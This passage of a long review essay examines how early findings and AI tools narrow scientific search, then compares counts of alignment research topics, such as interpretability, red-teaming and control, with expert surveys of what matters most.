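Seeing a ruby lowered the chance of finding a diamond by 56 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between sessions and payoffs. Earnings fell by only about 5%, because players who took the ruby earned more than usual on the first turn and lost money only on the second. Seeing a topaz had no significant effect on any outcome.

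The experiment provides good causal evidence because the information came from a random script, not from the players' own earlier choices. But the model predicts that nobody will explore after seeing a ruby, and some participants did. Participants who were more risk-averse in a separate task were more likely to stay with the ruby. Players in the model are indifferent to risk, so some of the fall in exploration may reflect caution instead of a wish to benefit from other people's exploration.

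Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three players to choose a mountain could earn anything from it, seeing a ruby lowered the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, though this result was only weakly significant. When only the first player could earn anything, the groups explored every mountain and the effect disappeared.

The game was simpler than real research. The participants knew that a fifth of the mountains held diamonds, whereas a geneticist does not know how many important genes remain to be found, or whether there are any. The game also ended after two turns, while a scientist with decades to use a discovery has more reason to explore.

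### Mouse genes as a natural experiment

To look for the same effect in real research, Hoelzemann and colleagues used DisGeNET, a database that scores the strength of the evidence linking genes to diseases. They called a link low-value if its score was below the 60th percentile, medium-value if it was between the 60th and 90th, and a breakthrough if it was higher. They then sorted 5,519 diseases by the best gene scientists had linked to each by 2000.

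Two rare diseases illustrate how early evidence can affect the breadth of a search. In 1982 scientists found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol, and the gene *APOA1*. Much of the later research followed that lead, and scientists did not identify the true cause, *ABCA1*, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, early work found only weak links. Scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene, *APC*, in 1991.

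In their abstract, Hoelzemann and colleagues report that diseases with promising early targets were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than those with only low-value early findings. They also emphasize a delay of 2.8 years. Both figures match an analysis limited to diseases with more than 25 papers. Their main comparison, which covers all the diseases, gives 10.5 points and 1.7 years. After a promising early finding, scientists studied 0.14 fewer new genes per paper, a drop of about a fifth from the average.

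These comparisons control for the type of disease and the number of papers, but a disease with a medium-value gene may simply have no better one to find. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore looked for a source of differences in early data that did not depend on the disease itself. Their argument has four steps:

1. A human gene with a counterpart in mice costs less to study, because scientists can experiment on mice. Such genes appeared in papers about 2.6 years earlier than comparable genes without one.
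2. Diseases differ in how many of their mouse-related candidate genes are of medium value. The count was 7 of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome.
3. If this share is higher, scientists are more likely to find a medium-value gene early. A share 10 percentage points higher raised the chance that a disease's best early gene was of medium value by about 7 points.
4. The share can then be used to predict each disease's early findings, and the predictions can be compared with what scientists found later.

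Economists call the share an instrumental variable. In the analysis using this method, an early medium-value finding lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points and delayed breakthroughs by about 16 years.

The method assumes that the share of a disease's candidate genes that are of medium value affects breakthroughs only through what scientists found early, which is doubtful. If more of the genes are of medium value, fewer can be breakthroughs, whatever order scientists study them in. The comparison group also included diseases that already had a breakthrough by 2000, which were 58% of the sample. Both problems make the effect look larger, so the 60-point estimate is weaker evidence than its causal method suggests.

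Another difficulty is that the scores partly measure attention. On a scale from 0 to 1, evidence from mice or rats adds 0.2 and the number of papers adds at most 0.1. A gene that is easy to study in mice can therefore move into the medium category partly because scientists studied it in mice.

The effect on breakthroughs also depends on the definitions used. It shrinks to about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, if the cutoff for a breakthrough is the 95th percentile or if the early period ends in 1995. It is about 5 points with scores from 2015 instead of 2020. The drop in exploration is more reliable because it appears in all of these versions.

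The timing of that drop also supports the model. In the years after scientists found a disease's first medium-value gene, the number of new genes studied per paper fell by 24% of its average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. It fell by 35% after a breakthrough, when scientists had less reason to keep searching, so a drop alone does not prove they stopped too soon. But the drop after a medium-value gene also occurred in diseases closely related to one with a known breakthrough, where scientists had better grounds to expect a more important gene existed.

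The evidence on competition is weaker outside the laboratory. Among the quarter of diseases with the fewest lead researchers, a medium-value early finding lowered the chance of a breakthrough by about 17 points. Among the quarter with the most, the estimate was 4 points, with a margin of error of about 30 points in either direction. These results fit the idea that competition protects against the streetlight effect, but they are too imprecise to confirm it.

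Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend that funders support broad projects that map a whole field, such as the Human Genome Project, rather than produce less data. Such projects leave fewer options unknown. They also suggest delaying the release of intermediate results unless strong evidence shows that a project is among the best, though this would keep useful information from people who could build on it.

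### AI tools and the breadth of research

Data may also narrow research through AI tools. Many of these tools need large datasets, so scientists who use them may move toward topics that already have plenty of data. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern in 41.3 million papers from biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The version accepted by *Nature* covers 1980 to 2025.

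To find papers that used AI, they adapted BERT, a language model, to classify titles and abstracts. They trained it first on papers from eight AI journals and conferences, and then on papers from a wider set of publications that the first version had identified as mostly about AI. It labeled 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI. Experts checked a sample of 1,320 papers, and the model's F1 score against their labels was 0.875. The model would miss papers that used AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract.

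Hao and colleagues measured breadth with text embeddings, which gave each paper 768 numbers that work like coordinates, so that papers with similar content were close together. They then calculated the "knowledge extent" of random batches of papers, which is roughly the diameter of the region that a batch covers. Unlike a Gini coefficient, this measure doesn't require a list of topics, and it accounts for how different the topics are. A batch about two similar proteins has a smaller extent than one about a protein and an earthquake.

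The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers were also less evenly spread within the space. Their citations were more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754, compared with 0.690 for other papers.

Papers that cited a given AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics (3.46%) than papers that cited a paper without AI, but they cited one another 22% less often. Hao and colleagues suggest that many researchers build on the same popular papers while paying little attention to each other, which leads to overlapping work. Of the factors they examined, data availability best explained which topics attracted AI research, while funding priorities and a topic's earlier impact made almost no difference.

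The 4.63% figure is a difference in distance within an embedding, so it does not mean that scientists abandoned 4.63% of topics. AI papers may look more alike because they share terms such as "neural network", even when they address different problems. Because AI papers are less than 1% of the total, science as a whole becomes narrower only if they replace broader work. Hao and colleagues compare AI papers with other papers, which doesn't show what the same scientists would have studied without AI.

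Hao and colleagues' causal evidence is weaker than the laboratory experiment's because nobody assigned AI tools to scientists at random, and the study had no equivalent of the mouse genes. Scientists who already worked on topics with a lot of data had more reason to adopt AI, so their choice of topic may explain their use of AI rather than the reverse. Researchers who used AI also published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations. This advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they could not fully establish causation.

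Most of the evidence also comes from older methods. The most common techniques included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which summarizes many measurements with a few. Results for large language models pointed in the same direction, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary. A language model that can read papers and propose experiments may depend much less on a large dataset for each topic, so it could affect the breadth of research differently.

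## Counting what alignment research studies, 2022 to 2026

Anyone who counts alignment papers has to choose the list of topics and the boundary of the field, because alignment research has no ready-made list like the genome. Several teams have counted these papers since 2022, and much of the difference between their results comes from these choices.

### Early maps

CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and emerging technology, made one of the early citation-based maps. It grouped scientific papers into clusters linked by citations, then looked for clusters on three topics: robustness (whether a system keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (understanding how a model works internally) and reward learning (having a system learn what its objective should be). CSET noted that these topics do not cover all safety research. A map with topics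 chosen in advance can show which of those topics are growing, but not which other topics researchers neglect.

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) used the papers' own text to find topics. They collected 707 preprints, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum (a curated discussion site where many alignment researchers publish), and blogs, newsletters, books and talks. They mapped each forum post and preprint by its title and abstract, using text embeddings like those in Hao and colleagues' study of AI tools. The k-means algorithm then divided these texts into five clusters by assigning each one to the nearest of five centers.

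The team named each cluster based on its most prolific authors and most common words. Alignment foundations was the largest, with 988 articles, followed by value alignment (670), tool alignment (593), agent alignment (567) and AI governance (383). These sizes give a Gini coefficient of 0.16 and an effective number of 4.6 out of a possible 5. This near-perfect balance may partly reflect the method, because k-means tends to produce clusters of broadly similar size, and clusters formed from existing papers can't reveal topics that have none. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of five clusters was partly subjective.

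In their data, a gap in collection looked like a change in the field. The number of preprints seemed to fall sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept increasing. The team suspected that its list of preprints, built by hand from a 2020 collection, was incomplete. It trained a classifier to tell alignment preprints from the other papers they cited, and applied the classifier to thousands of AI preprints. After the team added the papers this identified, the number of preprints grew as fast as the number of forum posts.

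### Two counts from 2026

In 2026 a team launched an online tracker of AI safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. The team used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by title and abstract into four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, and general AI research. The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety, assigned each of these to one of 17 topics, and scored how central safety was to each paper. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

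Silva and Oduro covered 69,290 papers published at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025: the same three, a fourth general AI conference, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society. A newer DeepSeek model first screened every paper, keeping doubtful cases, which left 3,172 candidates for the safety class. A second model, given longer instructions, then read the candidates, and the researchers dropped every paper in which safety was only a side note. This removed nearly a third of the candidates and left 2,182.

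Their list has 19 topics, the tracker's 17 plus two more. The table gives each topic's number of papers and share of the total.

| Topic | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
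| Red-teaming (attacking models to expose failures) | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards (filters and other defenses around a model) | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people struggle to check) | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Monitoring | 53 (2.3%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 (1.9%) | 19 (0.9%) |
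| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| Policy and governance | 26 (1.1%) | 21 (1.0%) |
| Control (getting useful work from a model that may be hostile) | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 (0.3%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Model organisms (models given a flaw on purpose, for study) | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
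| Biorisk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| AI welfare | 2 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | not listed | 91 (4.2%) |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | not listed | 13 (0.6%) |

Interpretability is the largest topic in both counts. The top four topics account for 73% of the tracker's papers, and the top three for 72% of Silva and Oduro's. Silva and Oduro point out that control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biorisk together account for only 28 of their papers, or 1.3%, although these are the dangers that the field emphasizes in public. In the tracker, the same four topics account for 101 papers, or 4.3%. Part of the difference may come from timing, since 43% of the tracker's papers are from 2026 and some of these topics are new.

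The two counts agree closely on how fast safety research has grown. Its share of accepted papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025 in the tracker, and from 1.5% to 4.0% and 6.4% in the other count. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both teams used DeepSeek models, nearly the same four classes and mostly the same topics, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

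### How reliable the labels are

The tracker's team revised its instructions to the model until the labels fit the team's criteria. It also published the model's reasoning for every safety paper, which lets readers check any label but doesn't provide an error rate.

Silva and Oduro tested their labels by giving samples of the papers to Gemma 4, a model from a different family. After they weighted the samples to match the full set, the two models agreed for 98% of papers on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics. They agreed for 85% on whether that concern was an important goal of a paper. But most papers pass the second test, so two models that labeled at random, with the same pass rates, would agree about 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for this, is

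κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

which gives (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or 0.46. A value of 0 would mean no better than chance, and 1 would mean perfect agreement. Silva and Oduro call this their weakest label.

One of the two researchers then reviewed 131 disagreements between the models and agreed with the study's label in 96. All 18 of the study's first-stage errors were cases where it kept a paper it should have dropped. The researchers intended errors to fall on this side because the second stage could still remove those papers. This review cannot detect cases where both models made the same mistake.

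The study reports agreement on topics only for broad groups, where it was 85%, so the counts for the rarest topics are uncertain. If the model put 1% of the 2,182 papers under the wrong topic, that would be 22 papers, nearly as many as the 28 on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biorisk combined.

### How concentrated the field looks

The next table applies the concentration measures to both counts, and shows what happens when the list of topics changes.

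| Papers and list of topics | Topics | Gini coefficient | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | 17 | 0.65 | 6.1 |
| Silva and Oduro | 19 | 0.72 | 4.9 |
| The same, without the two topics the tracker lacks | 17 | 0.73 | 4.5 |
| The same as the second row, merged into the researchers' seven groups | 7 | 0.46 | 4.1 |
| The same as the second row, with interpretability split into ten equal topics | 28 | 0.55 | 10.6 |

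The tracker's papers are less concentrated than Silva and Oduro's by either measure. Removing the two extra topics makes the difference slightly larger, so they don't explain it. Chance doesn't plausibly explain the concentration in either count. With an average of 115 papers per topic, random assignment would produce a Gini coefficient of only about 0.05.

The fourth row uses the same 2,182 papers as the second. Silva and Oduro arranged their topics in seven groups, and merging the topics in each group lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.72 to 0.46. Most of the tiny topics become part of larger groups. Control, with two papers, and biorisk, with one, join a group of 259 papers that also contains safeguards. The effective number also falls, from 4.9 to 4.1, which suggests more concentration, whereas the lower Gini coefficient suggests less.

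Splitting a topic can change the result just as much. Arb Research's *Shallow review*, the 2025 catalogue of the field, divides interpretability into more than ten research agendas. If Silva and Oduro had split their 761 interpretability papers equally among ten topics, the effective number would have more than doubled to 10.6. Neither division is wrong, but counting interpretability as ten separate research programs instead of one approach to safety makes a field with a dominant topic look much more varied.

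Including topics that nobody has written about would raise the Gini coefficient. Adding 19 topics with no papers, for example, would raise it from 0.72 to 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.72), or 0.86. Nobody knows how many such topics there are, so the Gini coefficient of alignment research has no single correct value. Comparisons over time with a fixed list of topics are safer, because the same choices affect every year.

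A topic's share of papers can be misleading when the field is growing. Silva and Oduro report that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 and "almost disappeared". But there were only 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so the number on agent foundations went from six to about eight. The share fell because the rest of the field grew, not because researchers abandoned the topic.

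### What the definition includes

How a study defines the field affects its counts as much as its list of topics does. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, classified papers from many of the same conferences. They selected papers that contained at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to judge whether each paper was relevant. Their definition of safety included robustness, uncertainty and formal verification, which Silva and Oduro mostly classified as reliability.

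Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers in both datasets. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels. Of the 1,882 shared papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27% as safety, 32% as general AI research, 31% as reliability and 10% as ethics. Some of the general papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning.

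These rules can also favor particular topics. Silva and Oduro count interpretability work as safety if it gives general insight into how models reason or represent information, even if it uses toy models. They count robustness work, on resisting attacks, as safety only if it concerns language models or AI agents, and classify it as reliability if it concerns narrow image-recognition systems. A looser rule for robustness or a stricter one for interpretability would narrow the gap between the two topics.

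The boundary may even have changed which topics appear largest in the field's early years. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's count, interpretability and monitoring made up 56% of safety papers in 2020. The rule about image systems probably explains some of this difference, because much early work on adversarial attacks involved images. The yearly totals were also tiny then, so a few papers could change the ranking.

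The list also mixes methods with dangers. Interpretability and red-teaming are ways of studying a model, while scheming and biorisk are things that might go wrong. A paper that uses interpretability to detect deception could go under either heading, but each count gives it only one. Silva and Oduro recorded a second topic when a paper had one, but their published table uses only the first, so the 28 papers do not include all the research relevant to catastrophic risk. Classifying every paper twice, once by danger and once by method, would give a better count.

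### What conferences miss

Conference data omit much of the field's work. The tracker's team notes that its data exclude workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. It recommends treating the data as a measure of how safety fits into wider AI research, not of safety research as a whole.

This omission affects some topics far more than others, because a conference count understates any topic whose researchers rarely submit to conferences. Kirchner and colleagues found that researchers tended to publish theory on the Alignment Forum and applied work as preprints. Alignment foundations made up 31% of the articles they studied, whereas agent foundations, the closest topic in the 2026 counts, makes up 1% to 2%. Places of publication do not explain the whole difference, because the two categories are not identical and the field changed a great deal after 2022.

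Control is a newer example. Arb Research lists 22 outputs on control between November 2024 and November 2025, including preprints and forum posts. The tracker has nine control papers from eight years of conferences, and Silva and Oduro count two. The conference counts can make control look almost unstudied because the researchers who work on it mostly publish elsewhere or publish papers that the classifier puts under another topic.

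Another approach is to collect papers by institution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, started with an existing collection of peer-reviewed safety papers. Because safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they added papers, including preprints, from 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. This method finds work that conferences miss, but it favors people who are already well known, so it is poor at finding neglected topics.

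The affiliations in the tracker suggest that dedicated safety organizations account for a shrinking share of the safety papers at conferences. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organization or funder on the team's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. These organizations publish more conference papers every year, but most of the growth comes from researchers elsewhere. A change in the topic shares may therefore reflect newcomers' interests rather than a change in the older organizations' work.

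### Papers, staff and money

Arb Research estimated the number of full-time staff for many of the agendas in its catalogue and listed some of each agenda's outputs from the year, but the two measures often don't match.

| Research agenda | Estimated staff | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100 or more | 57 |
| Safeguards | 100 or more | 6 |
| Sparse coding (breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable parts) | 50–100 | 44 |
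| Control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts) | 1–10 | 10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 3 | 6 |

Natural abstractions gets more attention than safeguards when measured by research outputs, but safeguards gets at least ten times as much when measured by staff. The largest group works on iterative alignment, in which company teams adjust models by optimizing what the models produce. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" do this work, but the two entries named after it list only 18 research outputs in total.

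This is probably because staff at AI companies spend much of their time on products and internal systems. A team that builds a chatbot filter can succeed without publishing anything, while a theorist's output is mostly papers and posts. Comparing topics by number of papers therefore understates the attention given to work that companies do themselves.

The staff figures are rough, however. The catalogue uses only public information, and each entry took about two hours. Some of its ranges span a factor of ten, and an output can appear under several agendas. Using language models to help collect and sort links also introduced errors. A reader from AE Studio, a company in the catalogue, found that the three outputs listed for its agenda had invented titles, although the links led to real papers. The catalogue now gives the correct titles.

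The catalogue's growth is also a poor measure of the field's growth. It has about 800 links, up from about 200 in 2023 and 300 in 2024. The catalogue says that its compilers "looked harder and the field has grown", and it puts the field's growth at about 20% a year. By contrast, the number of safety papers in the tracker doubled, from 370 in 2024 to 744 in 2025. The number of conference papers can grow faster than the field's staff if researchers from other areas of AI begin to write about safety.

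Funding would be a useful third measure, but nobody has published it by topic. Arb Research names the funders of most agendas but does not add up the amounts. The tracker's team searched the acknowledgments of conference papers and found that 120 credited Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), compared with ten for the next philanthropic funder. These counts don't measure how much a foundation spent on each topic, and they leave out the salaries and computing that companies pay for directly. The gap between staff and outputs for safeguards is a good reason to doubt that funding and paper counts would match as closely as they do in research on human genes.

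### Attack and defense in AI security

Some imbalances occur within topics, so a list of topics does not show them. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) compared papers that attack AI systems with papers that defend them. Zhang took 16 reviews from leading security conferences and sorted the papers they cited by main contribution. Removing duplicates left 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

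In another 21 surveys, the ratio of attacks to defenses averaged 2.15 to 1, but averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites four attacks for every defense and another cites four defenses for every attack, the two are balanced overall, yet their ratios of 4 and 0.25 average more than 2. Adding up the papers in Zhang's surveys gives about 1.6 attacks per defense, though this total may count some papers more than once.

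The ratio also depends heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. The most extreme review, on one type of attack, cited 34 attack papers for each defense paper, while reviews of a defensive method mostly cited defenses. Zhang also counted tools as attacks if they protect people from facial recognition, because they work by defeating an AI system. A different rule for these tools could change the ratio.

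The ratio of attacks to defenses also varied by where the papers were published. Among the cited papers, those from security conferences included 189 attacks and 90 defenses, or 2.1 to 1. Those from AI conferences included 332 attacks and 297 defenses, or 1.12 to 1. At the tracker's three conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, defenses slightly outnumbered attacks, so a count of only those conferences would not show a shortage of defense papers.

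Zhang argues that researchers have stronger incentives to publish attacks than defenses. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one model once, while reviewers expect a defense to withstand many attacks on many models without making them less useful. But Zhang acknowledges that companies often keep their defenses secret. Arb Research lists nearly ten times as many outputs for red-teaming as for safeguards but estimates at least 100 staff for each, which fits the secrecy explanation. The published literature may therefore be a poor guide to how much effort goes into defense, even if researchers outside companies do favor attacks.

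### Links between safety and ethics

Network studies measure which researchers work together rather than what they study. If two groups rarely collaborate, a problem that concerns both may get little attention from either. Roytburg and Miller built a network from 6,442 safety and ethics papers, linking authors who had written a paper together. They kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found that 83.1% of links joined people in the same field. That share was significantly higher than in networks where they randomly shuffled the field labels or rewired the links.

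They also emphasize how few people connect the fields. The top 1% of authors, ranked by number of co-authors, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence is typical of a network with some very well-connected authors rather than specific to the safety–ethics divide. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

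The 83.1% makes the labels look more clear-cut than they are. Roytburg and Miller scored authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of authors with at least two papers used both safety and ethics terms. Some may work seriously on both subjects, while others may only have used a word such as "fairness" in a safety paper.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for the divide in the papers' full text. They compared their 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, and had a language model score how much each paper discussed the other field and combined ideas from both. They classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Only 59 papers tried to bridge the fields, and 32 were confrontational.

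Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between safety and ethics, but their scores cannot detect a refusal. Any paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score, and many technical papers have no reason to mention it. A fairer test would use only papers on problems that both fields study, such as how to make a model's decisions understandable, and check how often each field cites the other's work.

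## Comparing alignment research with expert judgments of importance, 2025 to 2026

Paper counts cannot show bias without an estimate of how much each topic matters. Medical researchers can base that estimate on deaths and illnesses that have already occurred. The worst harms that alignment researchers study, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control, have not occurred, so no measure like the DALY exists for them and researchers have to rely on judgment to estimate their importance. Three groups of experts gave such judgments in surveys published in 2025 and 2026. The groups answered different questions, and none of their answers can be compared directly with paper counts.

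### Ratings of research areas

Of the three surveys, the one by O'Brien and colleagues comes closest to a list of research topics. They started from a published review of safety problems in language models, consulted about 15 experts, and listed 105 technical areas, excluding governance and policy. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. The participants made 546 assessments, about ten each and five per area.

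Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated their agreement with the survey's statements on each area's importance and tractability, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The promise score is the product of the two averages, so it cannot exceed 25. The table shows some of the results, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
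|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.2 |
| Evaluations for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.3 |
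| Safety and emergent behavior in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.6 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.5 |
| Access control and interface hardening (protecting models from theft) | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.1 |

Practical work ranked highest. Nine of the 15 most promising areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while mathematical theories of why deep learning works ranked near the bottom. Like access control, several kinds of security engineering scored high on importance but low on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas need more than the $10 million and two years that the tractability question allowed, which partly explains their low rank.

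The order at the top depends on very few people. Only three respondents rated the importance of the first area, and all of them gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its average would have fallen to 4.50 and it would have dropped from first place to a tie for fourth. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional.

The importance scale also has a low ceiling. Severe harm begins at 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, so a respondent could strongly agree with the statement whether they expected an area to prevent an accident with 200 deaths or human extinction, which would kill about 40 million times as many people. A count of DALYs would record that difference, unlike an average on a five-point scale.

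### Estimates of risk and calls for more resources

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives probabilities instead of levels of agreement. It reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to have catastrophic results by 2030. Such results included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, and the collapse of democratic norms.

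The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments take no extra precautions. It expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. The experts then made the same estimates assuming that everyone takes cost-effective precautions. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

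The second set of estimates, which covers the risk that remains after known precautions, may be the more useful guide for research. That risk is roughly equivalent to the disease burden that needs new knowledge, which Hagenaars and colleagues tried to separate from the burden that existing medicine can relieve. But new technical research is only one way to reduce the remaining risk. Alignment researchers can do little about unemployment, for instance, so a high estimate for that risk does not show that they neglect it.

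The choice of threshold affects this ranking too. The threshold for deaths is 10,000 times as high as the one O'Brien and colleagues used, while the threshold for financial losses is only ten times as high. A risk that mainly causes financial losses can therefore qualify as a catastrophe much more easily than one that mainly causes deaths. The risks also overlap. A cyberattack by a highly capable model could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so one cannot simply add up the 24 probabilities and convert them into shares of total importance.

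In February 2026, a third group said where additional resources should go, which is the question funders face most directly. The 59 people whose answers were published were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on human extinction and comparable disasters. They rated whether the community should devote more or fewer resources to each kind of risk, on a five-point scale from much less (−2) to much more (+2).

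The clearest result was for the risk that people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on this risk, and the average answer was +0.78. The average for takeover by a misaligned AI system was −0.14. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned toward more work on misalignment, and those who expected this later leaned toward less. When respondents could pick up to three of 14 sub-fields for significant extra investment, only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth. Advocacy was among the most popular choices, as was policy and governance.

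These answers are hard to use as estimates of importance because respondents had already taken into account what they believed current spending to be. A low score for misalignment could mean that they think it matters little or that they think it already gets plenty of money. Respondents also did not have to stay within a fixed budget, so they could ask for more of everything. One critic objected that the organizers had mostly invited people with similar views and had promoted memos in favor of work on human takeovers. An organizer replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading the memos.

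Still, both the summit's attendees and the much broader MIT panel put concentrated power among their leading concerns. O'Brien and colleagues covered only technical work, so their ratings cannot show whether the field gives this problem enough attention.

### Interpretability and multi-agent safety

The conference tracker lists 657 papers on interpretability and 45 on multi-agent safety, a ratio of about 15 to 1. Yet O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated two multi-agent areas as more important on average (4.57 each) than validating and applying interpretability methods (4.38). The promise scores are also nearly equal, at 17.5 for interpretability and 17.6 and 18.3 for the multi-agent areas, so a difference in tractability does not explain the gap in paper counts.

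This is a reason to suspect that multi-agent safety gets too little attention, but it cannot establish that there is a gap or how large it is, because the categories match only loosely. The tracker has one heading for interpretability, whereas the survey divides the subject among several areas. Developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's internal structure forms during training, scored 3.75 for importance, and the area that covers the mechanisms behind language models' reasoning scored 5.00. Using the first score to represent interpretability would make the gap look larger, while using the second would make interpretability look more important than multi-agent safety.

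There are also too few ratings to separate 4.57 from 4.38. Seven people rated each multi-agent area, and at least four of them must have given it a 5 to produce an average of 4.57. If one of the people who gave a 5 had given a 3 instead, the average would have been 4.29, below the figure for interpretability. If individual ratings of an area have a standard deviation of 0.8, an investigator would need about 120 raters for each area to establish a difference of 0.2, more than twice the number of people in the whole survey.

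Even with thousands of raters, a score on a five-point scale would not be a share of importance, because the largest possible ratio between two scores is 5 to 1. If every expert believed that interpretability deserved 15 times as much work as multi-agent safety, their ratings could not show it. Converting the scores to shares would make the field look badly unbalanced almost regardless of what the experts thought, mostly because the papers are concentrated in a few topics. If all 17 of the tracker's topics had the same score, the divergence between papers and importance would be about 0.76. If the four most popular topics scored 5 and the others 3.5, which is a wide spread for this survey, the divergence would still be about 0.59.

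### Asking experts to divide a budget

An investigator could solve the problem with the scale by giving experts the tracker's list of topics and asking each of them to divide 100 points among the topics as they would divide the field's whole effort. The answers would be shares, so they could be used directly in the divergence formula. An expert who wanted 15 times as much work on one topic as on another could give the first 30 points and the second 2.

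The table shows invented answers from two experts, with most of the topics merged to keep it short.

| Topic | Share of the tracker's papers | Expert A | Expert B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28.2% | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Multi-agent safety | 1.9% | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| All other topics | 69.8% | 72 | 68 | 70 |
| Divergence of the papers from the answers | | 0.23 | 0.001 | 0.06 |

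The field's divergence from the experts' average is a modest 0.06, but expert A thinks the field has its priorities badly wrong and expert B thinks they are almost exactly right. An investigator should therefore report the divergence for each expert as well as for the average, and check how far the experts diverge from one another. If they disagree with each other as much as they disagree with the field, the survey gives little evidence of bias.

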